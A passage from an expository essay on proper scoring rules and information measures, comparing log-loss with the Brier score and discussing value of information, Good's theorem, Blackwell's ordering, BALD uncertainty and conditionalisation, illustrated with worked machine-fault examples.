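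The proof fails for questions with two answers, because merging them would leave only one. The only remaining lossless change is swapping the labels, which does not change any entropy that is symmetric between the two answers. On yes-or-no questions, the Brier score therefore satisfies the axiom as well as locality.

With this axiom, Jiao and colleagues add a condition on how we describe the question. They argue that without it, the benefit of the evidence would have no unique value. The data-processing inequality instead concerns summaries of the evidence, and it has a counterpart for every penalty.

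A defender of the Brier score can reply that the test's benefit should sometimes depend on the list. If a mechanic scores a point for naming the right answer, the test raises the expected score from 0.80 to 0.90 with the shorter list, but only to 0.81 with the longer one, because a positive result leaves the mechanic guessing between the motor and the pump. The test is less useful for that task when the list is longer. The axiom suits someone who wants to measure the relation between the evidence and the question, regardless of how the answer will be used.

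### Bernardo's scientist

According to decision theory, a scientist should choose the experiment with the highest expected utility. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, started from the practical difficulty that scientists seldom have a clear idea of how useful their results will be. A recent commentary with the same title gives the example of a clinical trial of a diabetes drug, in which the scientist can test only a few doses and wants to learn as much as possible about how patients respond.

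Bernardo's solution was to treat the scientist's conclusion as a decision in itself. His argument has these premises:

- The scientist's decision is which probability distribution to report.
- The utility of the report is strictly proper, so the scientist does best to report the posterior.
- The utility is local and varies smoothly with the reported probability.

By the locality theorem, the utility of reporting q when the truth is x must then be

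A log₂ q(x) + B(x)

where A is a positive constant and B may be any function of the truth. After a particular result, the highest expected utility is −A times the entropy of the posterior, plus the average of B. Subtracting the highest expected utility before the experiment, and averaging over possible results, gives A times the expected information gain.

B drops out because the posteriors average to the prior. Suppose the engineer receives 5 extra points whenever a machine is sound. The expected bonus is 4 points before the test. After the test, it is 1.54 points if the result is positive and 4.86 if it is negative, and the average of these, weighted by the probability of each result, is still 4. An engineer's hope that the machine is sound, or a scientist's hope that the drug works, therefore does not affect which experiment is best.

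Different choices of B also allow the score to be presented in different ways. Duersch and Catanach prove that a forecaster still does best to report the posterior if the reward is the information gained relative to the prior. Here B(x) is minus the logarithm of the prior probability of x, so each reward is the log-score gain.

Bernardo's argument places Lindley's measure within decision theory, but it is not independent evidence for the logarithm, because it relies on locality. If the scientist's utility were minus the Brier score, the same steps would show that the best experiment is the one with the highest expected Brier gain. The commentary admits that locality is harder to motivate than propriety.

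The first premise also limits the result. It fits a scientist who publishes a distribution for others to use, but a doctor who must choose a dose cares about more than the quality of the report.

### Selten's objections

Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, considered how to compare probabilistic theories using experimental results. He proved that four properties single out the Brier score, up to a change of scale. McCutcheon quotes several of Selten's objections to the logarithm.

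One argument against the logarithm is that log-loss makes it "an unforgivable sin" to give zero probability to an extremely improbable event that then happens. Shuford and colleagues had raised the same problem, asking how anyone could give a student a score of minus infinity.

McCutcheon replies that the penalty is easy to avoid, since even a probability of one in a trillion gives a loss of only about 40 bits if the event happens. He also thinks the penalty is fair, because someone who gave the event zero probability should have been willing to bet against it at any odds, and to go on betting after every loss. Bickel describes a practical use of log-loss in a decision analysis course at Stanford University, which used it to mark a multiple-choice exam.

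Selten also objected that log-loss is too sensitive to differences between very small probabilities. Two forecasts can be as close as we like in Euclidean distance and still have expected losses that differ by any amount. He argued that a theorist usually has no good reason to assign an event probability 10⁻⁵ rather than 10⁻¹⁰, yet the choice could decide which theory scores better.

McCutcheon answers with a coin toss with three outcomes: heads, tails and "other", which includes landing on the edge. Suppose "other" has a true probability of 10⁻⁵. Reporting 10⁻¹⁰ instead adds only about 0.00015 bits per toss to the expected loss, and reporting 10⁻⁵⁰ adds about 0.0015 bits. The increase becomes large only for absurd reports, such as a probability with a billion zeros after the decimal point, which would add about 33,000 bits per toss.

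Even when every possible answer has a tiny probability, a forecaster often has good reasons for the exact numbers. A knockout tournament with 64 players has 2⁶³ possible sets of results, but a forecaster can calculate the probability of any one set by giving a probability for each match and multiplying them. Log-loss depends only on the 63 probabilities given to the actual winners, while the Brier score for the whole tournament depends on the probabilities of all 2⁶³ sets of results.

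McCutcheon's reply about the coin concerns averages, while Selten was concerned with comparing theories on limited data. If the coin lands on its edge, a theory that gave this outcome a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ loses 16.6 bits more than one that gave it 10⁻⁵. That would cancel an advantage of 0.01 bits per toss built up over about 1,660 tosses. This is right if both probabilities are meant literally. If somebody chose 10⁻¹⁰ only to mean "negligible", the comparison depends on an arbitrary choice.

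The Brier score has the opposite weakness. Suppose one boiler in a thousand explodes. Reporting that explosions are impossible raises the expected Brier score only 0.000002 above its minimum. Reporting 0.51 for heads on a fair coin adds 0.0002, so the Brier score penalizes this harmless error a hundred times more. With log-loss, the coin error adds 0.0003 bits, while even reporting a one-in-a-million chance of an explosion adds 0.0085 bits.

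Selten's last property, neutrality, requires that reporting p when q is true add as much to the expected penalty as reporting q when p is true. He argued that if one of two theories is right and nobody knows which, a fair score should treat them equally. The Brier score does this because it adds the squared distance between the two forecasts, which is the same in both directions. Log-loss adds the KL divergence, which is asymmetric. McCutcheon accepts Selten's other three properties, which log-loss also has, so the choice between the two scores depends on neutrality.

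He argues that the Brier score stops treating opposite errors equally when we add another question. Suppose that a press has a 1/4 chance of a fault and a lathe, independently, a 1/2 chance. One forecaster wrongly gives the press 1/2, and another wrongly gives the lathe 1/4. When the machines are scored separately, each error adds 0.125 to the expected Brier score. Now suppose both forecasters give probabilities for the four possible combinations of faulty and working machines, and each is right about the other machine and knows that the two are independent. The first forecaster's error then adds 0.063 to the expected score, and the second's adds 0.078.

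The two errors no longer count equally, even though neither forecaster has made a new mistake. Log-loss treats the errors unequally from the start, with excesses of 0.189 and 0.208 bits, but these stay the same whether we ask about one machine or both, because correct answers to an independent question do not change the penalty for each error.

### What a defender of the Brier score can still hold

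The strongest uniqueness results for the logarithm apply only to questions with at least three possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is also strictly proper, local and consistent with the Data Processing Axiom. A forecaster who answers only separate yes-or-no questions can therefore accept every premise of both arguments for the logarithm and still reject their conclusion.

This defence is harder to make when the questions are related or the forecaster wants to combine them. In McCutcheon's example, two forecasters agree that rain in New York and rain in Tokyo are independent. The first gives rain a probability of 1/2 in each city. The second gives 1/3 for New York and 4/5 for Tokyo. It rains in both. If we add the Brier scores for the two cities, where lower is better, the second forecaster wins by 0.969 to 1. If we instead score the four combinations of weather, the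 first wins by 0.75 to 0.844. With log-loss, the second wins by 1.907 bits to 2 under either method.

Anyone who defends the Brier score must therefore decide which questions to score and accept that the ranking may depend on them. That is reasonable if the forecasts serve a known purpose. Someone who faces decisions with thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a direct reason to use the Brier score, while log-loss would give too much weight to decisions about very improbable events. The Brier score's penalty is also bounded, which prevents one careless report from dominating a long record.

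In practice, the choice between log-loss and a quadratic score often makes little difference to rankings. Bickel examined five years of results from the Stanford exam, in which 1,030 students assigned probabilities to four possible answers for each of 15 questions. The correlation between students' ranks under log-loss and under a quadratic score equivalent to Brier's was 0.991 for the whole exam, and ranged from 0.906 to 0.999 for single questions. But an earlier experiment on forecasting share prices, with five answers per question, found correlations as low as 0.768 in individual sessions.

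Neither log-loss nor the quadratic score guarantees honest reports from people who dislike risk, because strict propriety assumes that the forecaster cares only about the expected score. Bickel cites a calculation in which a risk-averse forecaster who thinks an event has a probability of 0.9 does best under the quadratic score by reporting 0.64. He found that most distortions were smaller, and that log-loss was often the least affected.

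Some cases from the history of science also count against the Brier score as a measure of accuracy. But the Brier score's defenders can agree that log-loss is better for adding up evidence across questions and still deny that it is the right penalty for every purpose. Measuring learning in bits therefore requires accepting locality, the Data Processing Axiom or another principle that favours the logarithm.

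## Information about what, and for what purpose

Someone who accepts the logarithm can still object that measuring information in bits doesn't distinguish trivial facts from important ones. Suppose an engineer picks one of 1,024 machines in a warehouse at random. Reading its serial number gains 10 bits about which machine it is, while the fault test gains 0.358 bits about whether it works. A ranking by bits alone would put reading the serial number above running the fault test, even if the engineer only needs to know whether the machine works.

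This comparison mixes two questions: which machine it is, and whether it is faulty. If serial numbers have nothing to do with faults, reading one gains 10 bits about the machine's identity and none about its condition. An engineer who wants to know the condition should calculate both gains over the partition "faulty" and "sound", where the fault test gains 0.358 bits and the serial number gains zero. In *Generalized Information Theory Meets Human Cognition*, Crupi, Nelson and colleagues accordingly give the two variables in the formula different roles. X is the goal of the inquiry, and Y is something the inquirer can observe directly.

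### The choice of question

*On the Structure of Information* (Gottwald and Braun, 2024) describes an observation as a partition of the possible states of the world into blocks. The observer learns which block contains the actual state. One observation is more informative than another if its blocks subdivide the other's, but many pairs can't be ranked this way because neither partition subdivides the other.

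Suppose someone rolls a fair die out of sight. One informant will say which of the pairs 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 contains the number, and another will say whether it is odd or even. The first report gives 1.585 bits of information about the number but none about whether it is even, since each pair contains one odd and one even number. The second gives only 1 bit about the number but settles whether it is even. Neither report's grouping of the numbers subdivides the other's, so Gottwald and Braun would say that we need an objective before we can rank the reports.

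Choosing a partition, meaning the list of possible answers, specifies part of the objective, but entropy ignores how much each answer matters. Suppose a boiler is sound with probability 0.5, has a scratched casing with probability 0.25 and has a cracked tank with probability 0.25. One inspection shows only whether the tank is cracked, and another shows only whether the casing is scratched. Each has an expected information gain of 0.811 bits, although most owners would care much more about the crack.

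The owner could shorten the list to "cracked" and "not cracked". The tank inspection still gains 0.811 bits, but the casing inspection now gains only 0.123, because finding a scratch rules out a crack. Shortening the list works when the owner cares about a single distinction. It cannot represent that a crack matters fifty times as much as a scratch, because a partition either separates two answers or merges them.

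### The value of information

Decision theorists handle importance by giving each action a payoff under each possible answer. Let U(a,x) be the payoff of action a when x is the true answer. Someone with probabilities p who chooses the best action expects a payoff of

V(p) = max over a of Σ p(x) U(a,x)

The value of an observation Y is the expected rise in this best payoff:

Value of Y = Σ P(y) V(p_y) − V(prior)

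DeGroot studied this quantity in 1962 and later showed how familiar measures of uncertainty can be derived from it. If the action is to report probabilities and the score is logarithmic, the value is the information gain. If the action is to estimate a number and the penalty is the squared error, the value is the expected fall in variance. If the action is to name an answer and the score is one point for the right one, the value is the expected rise in the probability of the best guess.

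For the fault test, suppose a faulty part will cause a breakdown costing $100 and a new part costs $70. Replacing the part pays only if the probability of a fault is above 0.7. Without the test, the engineer leaves the part in place, at an expected cost of $20 per machine. A positive result raises the probability to 0.692, which is still too low, and a negative result lowers it. The engineer leaves the part in place either way, so the test is worth nothing, even though it gains 0.358 bits.

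If the part cost $65, the engineer would replace it after a positive result, and the test would be worth $1.10 per machine. The information gain would still be 0.358 bits, because it does not depend on prices.

At $70, one run of the test is worth nothing by itself, but two runs are worth $4.30 per machine, out of the $6 that certainty about the part would be worth. Two positive results, which have a probability of 0.17, raise the probability of a fault to 0.953, and replacing the part then saves an expected $25.29. An engineer who valued the runs one at a time would never start testing. The first run provides more than half of the total information gain from both, so here information gain is a better guide to whether testing is worth starting than the dollar value of the first run alone.

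### Good's theorem

The value of information can be zero but not negative, provided that the observation is free. I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967. Someone who observes Y first can choose a different action after each result, while someone who decides now must use one action for all of them:

Σ P(y) max over a of Σ P(x|y) U(a,x)

≥ max over a of Σ P(y) Σ P(x|y) U(a,x)

= max over a of Σ P(x) U(a,x)

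The inequality holds because the person who waits could always ignore the result and take the action that seemed best beforehand. The two sides are equal only if the same action is among the best after every possible result. For the engineer, that action is leaving the $70 part in place.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering a challenge from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Suppose we are considering a bet on a horse. Its probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it differs from its probability given that fact and many others. If probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence, both figures are correct, so Ayer asked why we should prefer to base our bet on the one that uses more evidence. Good replied that consulting evidence we already have is itself an observation, and that this observation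 is worth making whenever its cost is negligible.

Before Good, Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in a note unpublished in his lifetime, and Leonard Savage proved one in 1954. Torsell adds the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who gave two arguments in 1931 about a person making a series of bets. In the first, she assumed that the bettor's probabilities match the actual frequencies and showed that extra evidence never lowers the bettor's actual winnings. In the second, she dropped that assumption and showed only that extra evidence never lowers the winnings the bettor expects. Good's theorem is of the second kind, so it does not guarantee that evidence will help someone whose probabilities are badly wrong.

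The theorem also needs other assumptions. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof presupposes. Among other things, looking must not change what the payoff depends on. If opening a sealed machine lets in damp that can ruin the part, the probability of a fault depends on whether the engineer looks, and the proof no longer applies.

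The theorem also assumes that the person has exact probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that, under plausible existing decision theories, the theorem fails for people with imprecise beliefs. For example, suppose a bet on a fair coin wins $1.20 on heads and loses $1 on tails, for an expected profit of 10 cents. The bettor also knows of a machine whose probability of a fault could be anything from 0 to 1.

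Before the bet, someone offers to tell the bettor whether the claim "the coin landed heads if and only if the machine is faulty" is true. If the claim is true, the probability of heads becomes the probability of a fault, which could be anything. If it is false, the probability of heads becomes the probability that the machine is sound, which could also be anything. A cautious bettor who judges bets by the worst probability in the range would refuse the bet after either answer, and so would pay a few cents not to hear the answer. The proof does not cover this case, and it is disputed whether the case is an objection to imprecise beliefs or to the cautious rule.

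### When one experiment is better for every purpose

Some experiments are better than others whatever the decision. David Blackwell's ordering, which ranks experiments by whether one can simulate the other, turns out to pick out exactly these cases. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* states the theorem as the equivalence of three conditions:

- The first experiment can simulate the second.
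- The first is worth at least as much as the second to every decision-maker, whatever their payoffs.
- The first lowers expected uncertainty by at least as much as the second under every concave measure of uncertainty, meaning every measure whose graph never bends upwards.

The step from simulation to decisions is easy to prove, because anyone with the better experiment can simulate a result of the worse one and then follow the plan they would have used with it. The reverse step is harder, and its proof uses the geometry of convex sets.

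For example, a clerk's log that miscopies one test result in ten can never be worth more than the results themselves. If the new part costs $40, the results are worth $7.60 per machine and the log $4.08. The log's information gain and expected gain in Brier score are also lower.

A better experiment does not always yield more information on a given run. In an example from DeGroot, a measurement is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 3 under one hypothesis, and anywhere between 1 and 4 under the other. Two times in three it falls between 1 and 3 and provides no information. Otherwise it shows which hypothesis is true. Someone told only whether the measurement is above 2 always learns something, because the odds change by a factor of two. If the hypotheses start out equally probable, the full measurement still has the higher average gain, at 0.333 bits against 0.082.

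Most pairs of experiments are harder to rank. Ginebra concludes that the information in an experiment has many dimensions, and that no single number can capture it completely. With only two possible answers, we can check whether one experiment beats another for every purpose by comparing their values at every threshold for acting. The fault test has a higher information gain than the rival that catches only 60% of faults but never raises a false alarm. However, the fault test does not always have the higher value. The table gives the value of each per machine when a breakdown costs $100.

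| Price of new part | Replace if probability exceeds | Fault test | Rival test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.05 | $1.70 | $0 |
| $20 | 0.20 | $12.80 | $9.60 |
| $50 | 0.50 | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| $70 | 0.70 | $0 | $3.60 |

The ranking changes at a price of about $43. If the part is expensive, the engineer needs to be nearly sure of a fault before replacing it, and only the rival test can make them that sure. If the part is cheap, the engineer replaces it unless a fault is very unlikely. A negative result on the fault test makes a fault unlikely enough to skip even a $5 replacement, but a negative result on the rival test does not.

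### Inquirers without a decision

A defender of entropy can reply that these examples assume a known decision. Lindley proposed his measure for scientists who want knowledge about the world, and a scientist who publishes a result cannot foresee everything readers will do with it. A general-purpose measure seems right for that scientist.

We can test this reply by supposing that the engineer does not yet know the price of the part. If every price between $0 and $100 is equally likely, the fault test has an average value of $4.26 per machine and the rival test $4.36. So the engineer should choose the rival test, although it has the lower information gain. The Brier score, which weights all thresholds equally, ranks the two tests correctly.

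The average value is proportional to the information gain only if we weight thresholds as log-loss does, giving equal weight to equal ranges of the log odds. Thresholds between odds of 1 to 1,000 and 1 to 100 then count as much as those between even odds and 10 to 1. This weighting could suit a workshop whose spare parts range from ten-cent washers to engines, all protecting against equally costly breakdowns. But the weights near 0 and 1 add up to infinity, so they cannot be anyone's actual probabilities for which threshold the coming decision will have.

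Not knowing the decision is therefore a reason to use some broad measure, but not Shannon's in particular. Entropy meets the minimum requirements for such a measure. It never contradicts Blackwell's ordering, and an observation with no information gain leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so it is worthless for every decision. When Blackwell's ordering does not rank a pair of observations, choosing between them by entropy means making a substantive guess about which thresholds will matter.

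### How people choose questions

Psychologists have studied which measure people follow when they choose what to look at. Crupi and colleagues note that Shannon entropy is the most prominent model in their field, but say that in some tasks other measures describe behaviour clearly better. They cite 2010 work by Jonathan Nelson and other psychologists.

Nelson's group compared four measures: information gain, belief change, probability gain (the expected rise in the chance of guessing correctly) and impact (the expected absolute change in the probabilities). The first two always favour the same question. Earlier results fitted all four measures equally well, so the group used a computer search to design three experiments that would distinguish between them as clearly as possible.

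The two machine tests show how the measures can conflict:

| | Fault test | Rival test |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | 0.358 | 0.335 |
| Impact | 0.256 | 0.192 |
| Probability gain | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Chance of a conclusive result | 0 | 0.12 |

In the first experiment, participants learned the probabilities by seeing examples as often as they would naturally occur. They could then look at a feature of a new item before classifying it. Their choices of feature matched probability gain more closely than any of the other measures. Probability gain also matched their choices better than a simple rule of picking the feature most likely to give a conclusive answer, which would favour the same machine test.

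This is good evidence that people do not maximise information gain when they have to classify something. It is weaker evidence about curiosity in general, because the participants had a decision to make. For someone who wants only to classify correctly, probability gain is the value of information, so the participants chose sensibly for their purpose. People also behave differently when experimenters describe the probabilities in words and numbers, and Crupi and colleagues say those results had been puzzling.

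Crupi and colleagues respond by widening the choice of measures. They use a family of entropies that Sharma and Mittal introduced in 1975, with two adjustable numbers, an order r and a degree t:

[1 − (Σ p(x)^r)^((t − 1)/(r − 1))] / (t − 1)

Where the formula would divide by zero, we take the limit. Well-known entropies are special cases of the formula. The table applies four of them to an example from the paper, in which one of three viruses has caused an infection. The first set of probabilities is 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and the second is 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. Hartley and Shannon entropy are in bits.

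| Entropy | Order | Degree | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartley: log of the number of possible answers | 0 | 1 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| Shannon | 1 | 1 | 1.121 | 1.181 |
| Quadratic, as in the Brier score | 2 | 2 | 0.519 | 0.465 |
| Error: chance that the best guess is wrong | infinite | 2 | 0.510 | 0.300 |

Shannon entropy ranks the second set as more uncertain, while quadratic and error entropy rank the first as more uncertain. Entropies of lower order give more weight to improbable answers. At order 0, a virus with a probability of 0.02 counts as much as any other, and at infinite order only the most probable virus matters.

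Crupi and colleagues prove that entropies of the same order always rank sets of probabilities the same way by uncertainty. These entropies can still rank questions differently, because the degree affects the averages. Suppose an observation will move the probability of a fault from 0.2 to either 0.1 or 0.3, with equal chance. The average error entropy stays at 0.2. If we keep the order infinite but lower the degree to 1, the entropy becomes minus the logarithm of the highest probability, and its average rises from 0.322 bits to 0.333.

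Under that measure, relevant evidence increases uncertainty on average. Good's theorem implies that such an entropy cannot be the lowest expected loss in any decision, so it is a poor standard for how people should inquire, even if it describes what some of them do. Crupi and colleagues report that members of the family can account for results from both Wason's card task and the experience-based experiments. The family has two adjustable numbers, which make a good fit easier to obtain, so this result is less impressive than a fit by one fixed measure.

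They also answer the objection that axioms single out Shannon's entropy by pointing out that other entropies have their own axioms. They note that Shannon himself thought "the real justification" of such measures lay in their practical use.

### Noise and what can still be learned

The question of what information is about has become practical in machine learning, where some systems choose which examples to learn from. Researchers want such a system to ignore noise and pick examples that will improve its predictions. They therefore split its uncertainty into an aleatoric part, due to chance, and an epistemic part, due to lack of knowledge. A popular version of the split is

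H(Z) − average of H(Z|θ) = I(Z;θ)

Here Z is the outcome the system is predicting and θ is its model's parameters. The first term is the total uncertainty, the second is supposed to be the noise that would remain if the parameters were known, and the difference is supposed to be the uncertainty that more data could remove. Researchers call this difference the BALD score, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, and it is Lindley's expected information gain about the parameters.

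Suppose a workshop thinks the fault rate of a new make of machine is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. The probability that the next machine is faulty is 0.2, so the total uncertainty is 0.722 bits. Knowing the rate would leave 0.469 bits if it is 10% and 0.881 bits if it is 30%, an average of 0.675. By the formula, only the difference, 0.047 bits, is reducible.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) argues that researchers often mistake this estimate for the quantity it estimates. In the example, the estimate is a reduction of 0.047 bits. If the true rate is 10%, unlimited data would lower the workshop's entropy by 0.253 bits, more than five times the estimate. If the rate is 30%, the entropy would rise by 0.159 bits. The estimate is the average of these two changes.

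The estimate can also fail if the model is wrong. Suppose that half the machines are faulty, a rate that the workshop never considered. More data would convince the workshop that the rate is 30%, with 0.881 bits of apparently irreducible noise, although the real outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit. Bickford Smith and colleagues complain that researchers have used "aleatoric uncertainty" for the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data and the model's own estimate, which can all differ.

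Their alternative begins with a decision and its loss function. Like DeGroot, they define uncertainty as the lowest expected loss the decision-maker can achieve. The reducible part is how much this loss would fall, on average, after unlimited further data. To define it, we must also specify how the system learns and gathers data, since a workshop that only inspects one make may never learn about another. Nobody has unlimited data, so they recommend estimating how much the loss would fall with a realistic amount.

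One paper tested the BALD score on simple models that could learn exactly and were certain to find the truth eventually. The models started with 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 observations, and the errors were averaged over 50 random runs. The score was often a poor estimate of the long-run fall in predictive entropy, but a better estimate of how much information one more observation would actually provide about the model's parameters.

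Bickford Smith and colleagues found that total predictive entropy tended to be the better estimate of the long-run fall in the active-learning experiments they examined, yet systems that chose examples by the BALD score made better predictions. They suggest that the short-run gain matters when choosing the next example, though they do not claim that this holds in every setting. Another explanation is that choosing by total entropy makes a system more likely to pick noisy examples, just as it would favour the question about thrash metal in the guessing game.

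Even a perfect estimate of the gain about parameters can point to the wrong data, because some parameters hardly affect the predictions that the user needs. Suppose the workshop services only the make whose fault rate is 10% or 30%, but could also inspect a machine of a second make, whose rate it thinks is equally likely to be 5% or 95%. The rates of the two makes are independent. The expected gains from one inspection are:

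| | About the model's parameters | About the next machine to be serviced |
|---|---|---|
| First make | 0.047 bits | 0.003 bits |
| Second make | 0.714 bits | 0 bits |

A system that maximises information about its parameters would inspect the second make and learn nothing that the workshop can use. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore favour measuring the expected information gain about the predictions. They report that this can work better than targeting parameters, although targeting parameters is often better than choosing examples at random. The method requires the user to say which predictions matter. If the workshop expects to start servicing the second make next year, inspecting one now could be the better choice.

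## Becoming more certain and becoming more accurate

A well-chosen test can still make an engineer's beliefs less accurate. Suppose that a machine is faulty but tests negative, as one faulty machine in ten does. The engineer's probability of a fault drops from 0.2 to 0.027, and the entropy falls from 0.722 bits to 0.179. The engineer is now much more certain that the machine has no fault, but the log-loss on the true answer, "faulty", has risen from 2.32 bits to 5.21.

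If the same machine tests negative again, the entropy falls to 0.030 bits and the log-loss rises to 8.34. Entropy depends only on the engineer's probabilities, which are the same after a negative result whether the machine is faulty or sound. Belief change has the same limitation, since it is 0.197 bits after a first negative result in either case. To tell whether a forecast has improved, we also have to know which answer is true.

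### Log-score gain

The log-score gain is the fall in log-loss on the true answer. If x is the true answer and y is the result,

Log-score gain = log₂ [P(x|y)/P(x)]

It is positive if the evidence raises the probability of the true answer and negative if the evidence lowers it. For the fault test, the three measures are:

| Condition and result | Probability | Entropy drop | Belief change | Log-score gain |
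|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, positive | 0.18 | −0.169 | 0.816 | 1.791 |
| Sound, positive | 0.08 | −0.169 | 0.816 | −1.379 |
| Faulty, negative | 0.02 | 0.543 | 0.197 | −2.888 |
| Sound, negative | 0.72 | 0.543 | 0.197 | 0.282 |
| Average | | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.358 |

All three columns have the same average, but they differ for individual machines. The forecast improves most on a faulty machine that tests positive, even though the entropy rises. It gets worse on the 10% of machines for which the test is wrong.

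The average log-score gain equals the information gain because averaging log₂ [P(x|y)/P(x)] over P(x,y) gives the formula for mutual information. The two are guaranteed to be equal only if the average and the forecasts use the same probabilities. After a particular result, the engineer's best estimate of the log-score gain is the belief change, which is the expected fall in log-loss under the posterior.

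We can also average the log-score gain over the results for a single condition, which gives 1.324 bits for faulty machines and 0.116 bits for sound ones. By Bayes' rule, P(x|y)/P(x) equals P(y|x)/P(y), so the average for a given x is the KL divergence of P(y|x) from P(y), which is never negative.

Very misleading results are also rare, by the engineer's own probabilities. A result y divides the probability of the true answer x by P(x)/P(x|y). The average of this factor is at most 1, because weighting it by P(x,y) gives P(x)P(y), which sums to at most 1. So the chance that the factor is k or more is at most 1/k. A negative result on a faulty machine divides the probability of a fault by 7.4, so the chance of a result at least that misleading is at most 13.5%, and in this example it is 2%.

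### Reasons to expect an improvement

Bayes' rule needs a justification based on accuracy, because a person could follow some other rule and become just as certain. In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) gave one by treating accuracy as a kind of utility and comparing plans for updating, which specify the probabilities to adopt after each possible observation. A plan must give the same probabilities in any two situations where the evidence is the same. Otherwise the best plan would be to believe whatever is true.

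Greaves and Wallace proved that updating by Bayes' rule has the best expected accuracy of all such plans if the measure of accuracy is strictly proper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* uses strict propriety, in place of the Gibbs' inequality used for log-loss, to show that the posterior has the best expected score after any given observation, so it also has the best average over all observations.

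The same approach also gives a reason to gather evidence. Myrvold (2012), in *Epistemic values and the value of learning*, showed that the expected epistemic value of free learning cannot be negative, a counterpart of Good's theorem about payoffs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, investigating has a strictly higher expected value than not investigating if there is any chance that the evidence will change the person's probabilities. This again assumes a strictly proper score.

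Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that the average posterior probability of any fixed hypothesis must equal its prior. For a fault, the average is 0.26 × 0.692 + 0.74 × 0.027 = 0.2. If the engineer expected the test to raise the probability of a fault, they should have raised it already. It may therefore seem odd that anyone can expect to get closer to the truth.

But "whichever answer is true" is not a fixed hypothesis. A theorem called the principle of predicted improvement concerns the probability that a person gives to the true answer, whatever it is. It states that the expected value of this probability never falls when evidence arrives, and that it rises if the evidence is relevant. Before the test, the engineer expects it to be

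0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68

After the test, it is expected to be

0.18 × 0.692 + 0.08 × 0.308 + 0.02 × 0.027 + 0.72 × 0.973 = 0.85

To prove the principle, take one answer x. It contributes P(x)² to the expectation before the evidence and Σ P(y) P(x|y)² after it. By the conservation rule, P(x) is the average of P(x|y). The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so

Σ P(y) P(x|y)² ≥ P(x)²

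Summing these inequalities over all the answers gives the principle. The two sides are equal only if P(x|y) is the same for every result that can occur, which means the evidence has no bearing on x.

The figures for the two kinds of machine show how both rules can hold. The average probability of a fault rises from 0.2 to 0.626 on faulty machines and falls from 0.2 to 0.094 on sound ones, so it moves towards the truth in both cases. Sound machines are four times as common, so the smaller fall balances the larger rise and the overall average stays at 0.2.

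The rise from 0.68 to 0.85 equals the expected gain in Brier score, 0.170, because Σ P(x)² is 1 minus the Brier entropy. Ranking experiments by this rise therefore gives the same order as ranking them by expected gain in Brier score, which can differ from the order given by information gain.

The principle alone doesn't justify reporting the posterior, because the probability on the true answer is not a proper score. Reporting 1 for whichever condition the test favoured would raise its expected value from 0.85 to 0.90. The principle shows only that someone who updates by Bayes' rule can expect to improve. Greaves and Wallace proved that no other rule has a higher expected score when the score is strictly proper.

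### When the expectation is wrong

These arguments all calculate the expected improvement using the probabilities of the person who is updating, including those about how reliable the test is as well as whether the machine is faulty. Suppose the tester has drifted out of adjustment and is now right for only 70% of machines, whether faulty or sound. The engineer still believes it is right for 90% and updates accordingly.

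Each combination of condition and result has the same log-score gain as before, but the misleading combinations are now three times as common. The actual average is

0.14 × 1.791 − 0.24 × 1.379 − 0.06 × 2.888 + 0.56 × 0.282 = −0.095 bits

The engineer expects to gain 0.358 bits per machine but loses 0.095, even though the engineer's entropy falls by an average of 0.272 bits. The average probability assigned to the true answer still rises, from 0.68 to 0.72, because that measure penalizes confident errors less than log-loss does.

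We can separate what the evidence offers from what the engineer makes of it:

Actual average gain = actual information gain + error in the prior − average error in the posteriors

Each error is the KL divergence of the actual frequencies from the engineer's probabilities. The prior is correct, so its error is zero, but the posteriors have an average error of 0.172 bits. The drifting tester has an information gain of 0.077 bits, which an engineer who knew its real error rates would gain in full. An engineer who believes the old error rates would do better to ignore the tester unless it is right for at least about 74% of machines.

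A wrong base rate is less dangerous for log-loss. In the bad batch where nine machines in ten are faulty, the engineer's entropy rises on average, but the log-loss falls by 1.20 bits per machine. As long as the error rates are right, the average log-score gain is positive for faulty machines and for sound ones, so it is positive for any mix of the two.

The Brier score does not have this protection. On sound machines, the test raises the engineer's average Brier score from 0.080 to 0.097, because the occasional false alarms add more to the average than the many correct results take off. Suppose only one machine in a hundred is faulty, but the engineer still believes one in five is. The test then worsens the average Brier score from 0.092 to 0.100, although it lowers the log-loss by 0.128 bits. Both scores are strictly proper and the engineer has updated correctly, so the test would have improved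 both on average if the prior had been right.

Greaves and Wallace's theorem needs two further conditions, which Schoenfield (2017) identifies in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*. The person must be certain that whatever they learn will be true, and the things they might learn must form a partition. Schoenfield proves that if either condition fails, the best plan on learning P is to conditionalise on the fact that one learned P, rather than on P itself.

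For example, suppose an engineer is looking for a fault that is equally likely to be in the motor, the pump or the valve. A colleague who knows which part has failed will tell the engineer either "the pump is sound" or "the valve is sound", and will pick one at random if the fault is in the motor. The two statements overlap, because both are true if the motor has failed.

An engineer hears a colleague say "the valve is sound". If the engineer conditions only on the valve being sound, the motor and the pump each have a probability of 1/2 of being the part that failed, and the expected log-loss is 1 bit. But the colleague was certain to say this if the pump had failed, and only half as likely to say it if the motor had. Conditioning on having heard the statement raises the pump's probability to 2/3, lowers the motor's to 1/3, and reduces the expected log-loss to 0.918 bits.

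### Progress that makes the Brier score worse

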